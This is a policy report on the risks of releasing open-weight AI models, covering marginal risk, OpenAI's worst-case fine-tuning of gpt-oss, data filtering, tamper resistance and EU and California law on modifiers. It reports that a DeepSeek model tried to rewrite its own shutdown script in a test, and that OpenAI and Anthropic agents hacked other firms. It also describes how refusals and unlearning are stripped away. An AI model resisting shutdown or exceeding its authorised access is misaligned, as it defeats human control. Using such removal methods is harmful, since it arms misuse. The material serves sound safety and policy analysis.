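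The gap in cyber skills between open models and the best closed models had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI found for most of the open models it tested in 2025. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before similar capability becomes available without the same safeguards. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

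Whether the gap has kept narrowing is less clear. AISI's comparison models came out before April 2026, when two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. In the later joint test, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 also suggests that open models are still behind.

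On Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, the average lag for open models was three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, a small change for a measure of this kind. The LessWrong post found a gap almost twice as large on benchmarks with private questions, which may explain why other estimates are higher. Developers of open models may be training for the public tests, deliberately or not. But people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies for the open models, and hosting faults could make those models look worse than they are.

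All these figures cover past models, because nobody can yet know how long open models will take to match the closed models of December 2026. They also don't measure the second number in the formula, the time until another *open* model would have appeared. Raschka's data allow a rough estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best closed models took 84 days to go from Ergo's level to Kimi's. If Amazon improved at the same pace after releasing Ergo on 1 December, it would match Kimi K3.1 Pro in late February 2027, a little under four months after Moonshot published the weights. Another developer could get there sooner. On this estimate, Moonshot's decision made an open model of that level available months rather than years earlier, which is still long enough to matter if the extra harm per month is high.

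### The objection that small steps add up

If every developer compares its model only with what is already available, each release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. For example, if ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, the total risk rises by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A developer can compare its model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available, and the paper found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline to use.

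Williams and colleagues add that the comparison is unreliable. A company seldom knows exactly what a competitor's model can do or how well its safeguards work, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that those safeguards are weak. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model can add harm even if it is no more capable than the first. They say an aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

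*Marginal risk is BS*, another LessWrong post, rejects the idea of marginal risk altogether. It compares the idea to a careless laboratory excusing its own risk of starting a pandemic by pointing to other careless laboratories. In the comments, the post's author argued that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter disagreed, giving the example of three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The arithmetic supports the commenter. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.2^3 = 99.2%, and it falls only to 96% if one developer stops. Each developer can truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points, even though the three together make disaster almost certain.

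Defenders of marginal risk can accept this arithmetic and still argue that a developer who holds back a model others are about to match prevents little harm and gives up all the benefits of release. On this view, if the total risk is too high, the remedy is a limit that applies to everyone. The NTIA took a similar position. It used marginal risk to avoid treating open models more strictly than comparable alternatives, but added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

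Defences can also improve between releases. If each of the ten releases raises risk by 5% but better security then lowers it by 3%, the total increase is about 20% instead of 63%. These figures are invented too, and the result depends on whether defenders keep up. Old open models remain available, so defenders can never stop protecting against them.

A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would reveal the accumulated increase, but once total risk is above the limit, every new model fails the test, even one that adds no risk. Developers therefore need both comparisons, one to judge what a particular release changes and the other to judge whether the total risk is tolerable. Tse and colleagues combine the two. They propose more testing the closer an open model is to the best closed ones, and the most for a model that surpasses them. They also ask developers to review periodically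 whether the accumulated risk calls for a stricter threshold.

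## What can the original developer do before release?

The original developer cannot patch or withdraw weights that other people hold, so it has to take precautions before release. The most common safety test counts how often a model refuses harmful requests. This reveals little about the risk of an open model, because the test covers the version the developer uploads, which someone planning harm can modify before using it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, treats whether safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning as the test that matters for any open-weight release.

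Suppose Heron Chat refuses 99 out of 100 questions about dangerous pathogens. The model may lack useful knowledge, or it may contain a great deal that it has been trained to withhold. This difference matters fairly little while the company runs Heron on its own servers, but it matters a great deal after release, because trained refusals are inexpensive to remove. The company therefore has to estimate how dangerous a skilled person could make Heron by modifying it.

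Tse and colleagues cite evidence that larger models have a wider gap between what they will do with safeguards and what they can do without them. They want developers to estimate this gap before training starts, while it is still possible to change the model's size or data.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its own researchers tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it to be as capable as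 possible in biology and computer security. They left out self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level and that a little extra training would not change that.

On one set of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the hostile training, it scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. A developer who tested only the released version would have missed that the model could be trained to outperform experts on these questions.

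The researchers compared the retrained model with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for serious risk. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average across those tests, gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than a DeepSeek R1-0528 that could browse the web.

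Security training on 264 practice challenges like those set in hacking competitions improved the model's results on professional-level challenges by no more than the margin of error, and o3 remained ahead. On simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and persisting with a task, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in those skills.

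An attacker can also try again. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws might be willing to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a live system would probably attract attention.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used the results to answer two questions. The first, about the absolute level of risk, was whether the retrained model reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in computer security. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that it did not. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI thought this unlikely because another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most tests.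 Wallace and colleagues warn that developers need to ask both questions, because a series of small advances could eventually take open models past the threshold.

The researchers lacked the capacity to give the other open models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added. But they may have understated its abilities by using little training data and simple tools, and by not adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. A state could also spend far more than the attacker they imagined. OpenAI was also testing a model it wanted to release, and an outside group took part in only some of the work.

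More than a year later, Tse and colleagues still use this study as their example of a worst-case test, and they consider such testing necessary before any open-weight release. But the study's security result, that gpt-oss performed poorly, describes a model from 2025. By October 2026, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, so the developer of a current model could not rely on that result.

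### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also reduce the worst-case harm from a model by filtering hazardous documents out of its pretraining data. Fine-tuning easily brings back information that a model contains but withholds. If the model never learned the information, an attacker has to find it and train the model on it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested data filtering by training several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed. A fast first pass flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and a slower classifier could then check them. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on tests of the removed subject and no worse on unrelated tests.

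The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as defences added after pretraining had withstood.

The resistance looks less impressive when measured in money. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about three and a half hours and $14 at the speed and price assumed earlier for a rented chip. The harder part for an attacker is collecting a couple of thousand books' worth of suitable text and knowing enough biology to select it. Filtering therefore protects better against amateurs than against a well-staffed laboratory.

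Filtering also failed when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models could use it, because filtering limits what a model remembers but not its ability to reason about a document it is given. A search tool can supply information in the same way, and people increasingly run models as agents with web access.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. It had filtered hazardous material from the pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering had brought no easy safety gains, though the result might also mean that attackers would gain little from training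 the model on the biology data OpenAI left out.

The two findings are compatible, because halving the biology in a model's training data still leaves a great deal, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a whole area of knowledge. Casper and colleagues, whose review covers both studies, suspect that the details of the filtering matter. They add that developers rarely publish how much they filtered, which makes comparison difficult.

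They conclude from the wider literature that filtering gives the most lasting protection when it removes an entire scientific or engineering field. It does not seem to produce durable safeguards for simple tendencies, such as toxic language, or for very narrow scientific topics. Tse and colleagues cite *Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that filtered models resist hostile fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues cite it as an example of work on tendencies, where the protection does not last.

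Larger models may be harder to protect by filtering their training data. They may learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses, or piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless text. Filters also have to work in many languages, and a developer may discover a filtering mistake only after an expensive training run. O'Brien and colleagues' filter also removed many harmless documents.

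Computer security is a particular problem because finding a flaw takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. A developer who filtered out everything useful to attackers would end up with a model that is poor at defense, and perhaps at programming too. Alibaba and Tencent have nevertheless announced that they will make their advanced models less capable of carrying out cyberattacks, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report.

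### Making safeguards harder to remove

Tamper-resistant training aims to make the safeguards hard to remove from a model that already has dangerous abilities. In one common approach, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack makes little progress. Ideally, removing the safeguards would then take almost as much work as training the model again. A related method, unlearning, is meant to erase particular knowledge from a finished model.

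Neither method has produced a reliable safeguard. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading unlearning methods. Attackers have also defeated unlearning by editing the model's internal activity, without further training. These results suggest that unlearning mostly hides knowledge instead of erasing it. Even where unlearning works, a model that learns well from its prompt can pick up the missing knowledge if the prompt contains it, a weakness that filtering shares.

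An attacker has a basic advantage over the developer, who must prepare for every method of changing a model, including fine-tuning, merging, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and quantization, and cannot update the defence after release. The attacker can see all the weights and try one method after another until something works. A defence can therefore pass its designers' tests but fail against an attack only slightly different from the ones they tried.

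Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can only make an attack take more work. Raising the cost from $50 to $5,000 would stop most hobbyists if each had to remove the safeguards themselves, but one person can pay the $5,000 and publish the modified model for everyone else to use for free. People already share removal tools and compressed copies on Hugging Face in this way.

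Some researchers are trying to concentrate dangerous abilities in separate parts of a model during pretraining, so that the developer can leave those parts out of the release, but they have shown this only at small scale. Others want to encrypt the weights so that they run only on authorised hardware. Nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model, and it would also take away much of what people value about open weights.

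### Setting a lower threshold for open models

Since no safeguard is dependable after release, Concordia AI and Z.AI propose that developers be more cautious about which models they release. The framework by Tse and colleagues divides the people who might misuse an open model into four groups:

- **Ordinary users** run the model as it is, with published prompts and tools for getting around its refusals.
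- **Skilled developers** can fine-tune or edit it on a single machine.
- **Professional teams** can retrain all the weights and build the model into larger systems.
- **Well-resourced actors** have computing power, private data and expertise comparable to the original developer's.

Ordinary users can run an uncensored model that only a professional team could have made, so a developer cannot assume that most people will encounter the original safeguards.

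The developer of a closed model can assess the product as customers use it, with its refusals, filters and monitoring. Tse and colleagues want the developer of an open model to assess the most that a well-resourced actor could do with the weights. They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because more people can use it in more settings and nobody supervises them.

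They do not say how much lower the threshold should be. The developer weighs the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it and the places where they might run it against society's ability to cope. Better screening of DNA orders, for instance, could make a model with some knowledge of pathogens less dangerous. Leaving the threshold open avoids false precision, but two honest developers could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

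The assessment places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and follow-up. This standard is demanding because the risk must be acceptable even for versions that people have uncensored or trained to do harm. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, and in the red zone it suspends the release. If the developer discovers only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, it can no longer suspend the release and has to rely on platforms, defenders and other outsiders to limit the damage.

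Practice for open and closed models differs most in the yellow zone. A company with a closed model can check customers' identities, filter their requests and keep selling. For an open model, the yellow zone often means offering a hosted service, or access for approved researchers, while the developer decides whether to widen access.

The framework leaves out loss of control, in which people can no longer steer, correct or shut down an AI system. Tse and colleagues explain that there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes this risk worse than offering a closed service, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. However, the red zone uses limits from a companion framework that does cover loss of control.

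DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. Anyone can run a downloaded copy without those filters. This result is a reason to doubt that the risk of losing control is the same for open and closed models, though one artificial test doesn't show that open release makes a real loss of control more likely.

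### Staged release and DeepSeek's conditions

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the risk that people could use its abilities for harm. Vetted security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions. The company then widened access and offered the model through an API. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until then, it could still have fixed a problem or stopped the release.

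Tse and colleagues present this as good practice but do not say what the partners found or whether Z.AI changed anything as a result. Staging can reveal dangers and give defenders a head start, but it cannot make the final weights less capable. The version that Epoch AI used against Firefox had gone through this process.

DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026 by setting out when it would not publish weights at all. Its Chinese-language *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* requires separate approval for offering a model as a hosted service and for releasing its weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng, 2026), DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers for each risk.

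| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | Analysis against red lines; protective measures, preferably ones that survive release; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
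| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin; approval by the ethics committee |

Rating each area separately prevents an unremarkable average from hiding a dangerous capability in one area. DeepSeek also tests every candidate for open release without the filters of its hosted service. It distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). A model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so poses a different risk from one that also tends to deceive them.

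A model's tendency to behave well offers little reassurance when its weights are open, because someone can train that tendency away. DeepSeek's test without filters is also weaker than OpenAI's, because it leaves the refusals in the weights intact. Unless DeepSeek also removes those refusals, it will measure how the model behaves as downloaded, but not how it could behave after someone modifies it.

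A model's tier also depends on what other developers release. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that slightly surpasses every open model at cyberattacks and therefore belongs in L2. If Moonshot then publishes a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only an ordinary assessment, although it is as dangerous as before. This is the weakness of judging models by marginal risk. DeepSeek partly addresses it by recording each release's contribution to the cumulative risk. The L3 condition is an absolute red line, so competitors' releases do not affect it.

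Outsiders will find it hard to check whether DeepSeek keeps to the conditions. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but does not have to. However, the policy separates the people who evaluate a model from those who manage its release, and DeepSeek promises that each model card will list the risks assessed and the reasons for publishing.

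The policy's status is uncertain. Guancha found on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and described its contents from copies that users had saved. DeepSeek could reinstate the policy unchanged, revise it or abandon it. Because the commitment is voluntary, the company could also drop a reinstated policy at any time.

### What an open community could afford

Filtering is the most affordable of the stronger measures. Casper and colleagues estimate that O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% as much compute as the training run that followed. The compute needed for filtering depends mainly on the amount of text, not on the size of the model being trained. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for Apertus, would take about 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP. One per cent of that is roughly 1,700 hours on the chip in the earlier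 example, or $7,000. This estimate is rough, but even several times that amount would be a small part of a public consortium's budget.

Finding people who know which biology is dangerous is harder than raising $7,000. Partnerships can help, as when EleutherAI worked on *Deep Ignorance* with AISI. Unlike companies that keep their data secret, communities that publish everything they collected, including what they filtered out, give attackers the material to restore the missing knowledge. To avoid this, they would have to publish only the filtered dataset, which makes the project slightly less open.

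Most communities cannot run a full worst-case test. For its test, OpenAI had its own training software, biology questions written by specialists and a budget modelled on a wealthy attacker's. A community could instead fine-tune away its model's refusals for perhaps a few hundred dollars, then compare the result with existing open models on public tests. If its model is clearly weaker in every dangerous area, that comparison may be enough. Tse and colleagues recommend only simplified evaluation and self-governance for models well below the frontier. A community whose model comes close to the best open ones, or is unusually good at biology, would need help from a public institute or a company with the right specialists.

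Controlling access to the model is a bigger obstacle to staged release than money. A community can let a few outside researchers test the weights first, although restricted weights can leak quickly, as Meta's LLaMA weights did. Offering the model through an API is safer but means paying for servers and monitoring, or persuading a hosting company to provide them. Projects that publish versions saved during training could hold back the later ones until testing is complete, since the last of these may be almost as capable as the finished model.

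Tamper-resistant training is a poor use of a small budget for now, because the protection is easy to remove. Communities can contribute more by studying it on small models, where experiments are cheap and anyone can try to break the protection. A release committee like DeepSeek's costs almost nothing, but a group of five volunteers cannot easily keep the people who built the model separate from the people who decide whether to publish it. The group could ask members of another project to make that decision.

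## How do laws divide duties between original developers and modifiers?

Lawmakers have mostly assigned duties to AI developers according to how much compute they use. A developer takes on duties when its training run passes a threshold, and a modifier does so only after a large amount of further training. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all work this way, as would California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Other laws ban tools for a particular harm, such as apps that undress people in photographs, regardless of compute.

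| Law | Status in December 2026 | The original developer has duties above | A modifier takes on duties above |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies to new models since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | 10^23 FLOP, with further duties above 10^25 | One third of the original training compute |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million |
| SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP, possibly including the base model's compute |
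| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Close to SB 53 after amendment |

### What the EU asks of a model's provider

The AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, such as a chatbot or a note-taking app, and another for the general-purpose models inside them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models and developers the second set covers. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. BLOOM exceeds this threshold, at roughly 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, but INTELLECT-1 does not, at about 6 × 10^22.

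Whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name is its "provider". Providers have five basic duties:

- write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, on request;
- write documentation for companies that build the model into their products;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content;
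- appoint a representative in the EU, if they are based outside it.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones, but the European Commission (2025) will not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model safe. This position is especially sensible for open-weight models, since people can remove the safeguards.

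In the EU, uploading weights to a public repository counts as placing a model on the market. The provider is the uploader, not the platform that hosts the files. When a consortium publishes a model, the provider is usually its coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself. An open community that releases a large enough model therefore needs someone to take responsibility for it. Placing on the market covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, so it may not include a hobbyist whose upload has no connection to a business.

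### Where the open-source exemption ends

Providers of open-source models don't have to write either set of documentation or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, because published weights reveal little about the data used to train the model.

To qualify, a provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission rules out research-only licences, like the one Meta used for LLaMA in 2023, and licences that require a further agreement for some commercial uses. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires such an agreement, so it probably wouldn't qualify. A licence may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety if the ban is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. The harmful-use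 restrictions in BLOOM's licence might meet those conditions.

The provider also can't charge for the model, directly or indirectly. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) lists mandatory paid support and ad-funded exclusive hosting among the practices that disqualify a release, while optional paid services are acceptable.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose providers have every duty regardless of the licence. Apertus, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the threshold for systemic risk and seems to be the kind of project the exemption was written for. Mistral Large 4, at up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is probably above the threshold, and Kimi K3 would pass it after about 16 trillion tokens of training. The exemption therefore mostly benefits communities and research institutes, and does not help the companies with the strongest open models.

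Some of the systemic-risk duties don't suit companies that release their models' weights publicly. Protecting weights from theft has no purpose once they are public. The duty to assess and reduce risk lasts for the model's whole life, but after release the provider can only assess the risk from copies that other people hold, not reduce it.

### The one-third rule

The Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider. The general test in the Commission's guidelines is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use training compute as an indicator of such a change, so a modifier normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

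The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Each token of further training takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) = 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP, so a modifier reaches the threshold after 5 trillion tokens. At the chip rental price assumed earlier, that would cost about $2.3 million.

A modifier may not know how much compute the original developer used and may have no way to estimate it. In that case a fixed figure takes the place of the fraction:

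| Original model | Threshold when its compute is unknown | The same threshold in tokens, for 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No systemic risk | A third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 79 billion |
| Systemic risk | A third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.9 trillion |

The example model is below 10^25 FLOP, so the first row applies, and the threshold drops 63-fold, from 5 trillion tokens to 79 billion. A modifier could reach that for about $37,000. A modifier can therefore take on extra duties because the original developer didn't disclose the model's training compute. In practice, many modifiers can avoid the lower threshold, because they can estimate the compute from a published parameter count and token count.

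Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens, as in the earlier example, uses a fifty-thousandth of the compute set by the main threshold and roughly an eight-hundredth of that set by the lower one. The compute is the same whether the modifier trains the model on clinical notes or trains away every refusal. Merging two models or compressing one involves no training at all.

The Commission based the threshold on compute because it expects that anyone who trains a model that much further will have changed it noticeably and used a good deal of new data. It made the threshold relative because the same data takes more compute to process on a larger model, so a single fixed number would treat modifiers of large and small models differently. It concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly a preparation for the future.

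Cursor's Composer 2 may be one of the few modified models that exceed the threshold. Cursor reportedly used about three times as much compute to modify Kimi K2.5 as had gone into the original model, or about nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor would be its provider in the EU.

A lawyer could still argue that removing a powerful model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, however little compute that takes, because the general test mentions risk and the one-third figure is only indicative. But in its answers to common questions, the European Commission says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass the one-third threshold. The Commission also notes there that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Until a case reaches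 the court, someone who publishes an uncensored fine-tune has little reason to expect the Commission to treat them as a provider.

### What a modifier owes, and who covers the rest

A modifier who becomes a provider has narrower duties than the original developer. The modifier's documentation need only describe the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary need only cover the data the modifier added. However, if the original model has systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report incidents.

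Responsibility is unclear for modifications below the threshold. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) observes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must keep the documentation accurate after a smaller modification. The documents may therefore go out of date with nobody obliged to correct them. Orrick takes this omission to imply that the original provider remains responsible, except perhaps where the modifier sells the model under its own name.

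That reading is hard to reconcile with another part of the guidelines. The Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life when its provider keeps developing it, but says "different considerations" apply when someone else modifies it. A developer could reasonably conclude that it isn't responsible for a model someone else has fine-tuned.

The Commission may expect original developers to consider small modifications, judging by one of its reasons for the one-third rule. It says that the original provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, which implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, the developer of a powerful open model should consider before release what happens when someone removes its refusals, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, although the person who removes them has no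 matching duty.

The guidelines also do not specify whether repeated modifications add up, according to Orrick. If a company fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model six times, using a trillion tokens each time, no single round reaches 5 trillion, but the total does. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total in case the rounds are counted together.

Orrick suggests that original providers protect themselves with contracts that require customers to report modifications, allow audits and pay any resulting fines. This works when a company licenses a closed model to a few known customers. Someone who publishes weights for anyone to download has no list of users to audit, and a licence with such terms might no longer count as open source, in which case the provider would lose the exemption.

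### Original developers who exclude the EU

An original developer outside the EU can also try to stay out of the scheme. Normally, if a company builds a foreign model into a product and sells the product in the EU, the model's original developer becomes its provider there, even if the developer never offered the model in Europe. The guidelines make an exception for developers who have excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The company that built the product then becomes the provider of both the model and its own system.

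For example, if the company behind Heron publishes the model from outside the EU and its licence forbids European use, the note-taking start-up that sells its app in France would be legally responsible for Heron. It would need to document a training run it had no part in, and it would probably also breach the licence. The exception therefore gives European companies a strong reason to avoid such a model.

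Some exclusions are only partial. Meta's terms for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU, but allowed Europeans to use products that contained the models. This probably wouldn't count as an unequivocal exclusion, since Meta expected the models to reach European users.

### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the rules for general-purpose models stay in place. The one-third figure comes from the guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission can revise it without new legislation.

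The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, and that the office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

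The best-known cases so far concern closed models. In September, after incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) called this remark new for Brussels. By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) noted that lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. A recall would work well against either company because each can switch off its own service, but a recall of an open model would reach only the provider and perhaps the hosting companies.

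Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These models include Qwen3-235B-A22B, the Llama 2 and 3 models, and many of the other base models that people have made uncensored derivatives from.

### SB 1047, California's vetoed bill

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) was the most ambitious attempt to make original developers responsible for models derived from theirs. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

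The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, test the finished model, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to stop the model and its derivatives from causing "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from weapons, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or harms of similar gravity. Developers could not have released a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm.

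Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become a developer only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. At the chip price used earlier, that much compute costs about $33 million. For a model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP, the compute threshold is almost the same as the EU's, which is one third of the original model's training compute. Below the threshold, SB 1047 was meant to leave the original developer responsible, while the EU guidelines do not specify who is responsible.

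The final wording of California's SB 1047 divided these duties badly. Its definition of a derivative includes fine-tuned copies that took no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, it excludes cheaper fine-tunes, which are the ones that most often remove refusals. The earlier version set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) had no cost condition here, so the final text looks like a drafting mistake. It might not have mattered much, because the bill separately required developers to test for the risks of later modification, including the removal of safeguards, and a court could have found that the original model "materially enabled" whatever someone did with the cheap copy.

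Critics thought the bill would end the release of powerful open models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that developers cannot predict every use of their models and that the bill would punish them for other people's misuse. Li also objected to the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, which critics called a "kill switch". Li argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if its developer could delete it.

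The second objection was wrong about the final text, which applied the shutdown duty only to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The committee had already assured open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would contain no shutdown switch. Defenders also pointed out that the bill affected very few developers and required risk assessments that the large companies already claimed to carry out. The bill used a form of marginal-risk test, since it did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. It would not have covered any open model of the time. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open release that year, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by Meta's figure, which was below the bill's threshold.

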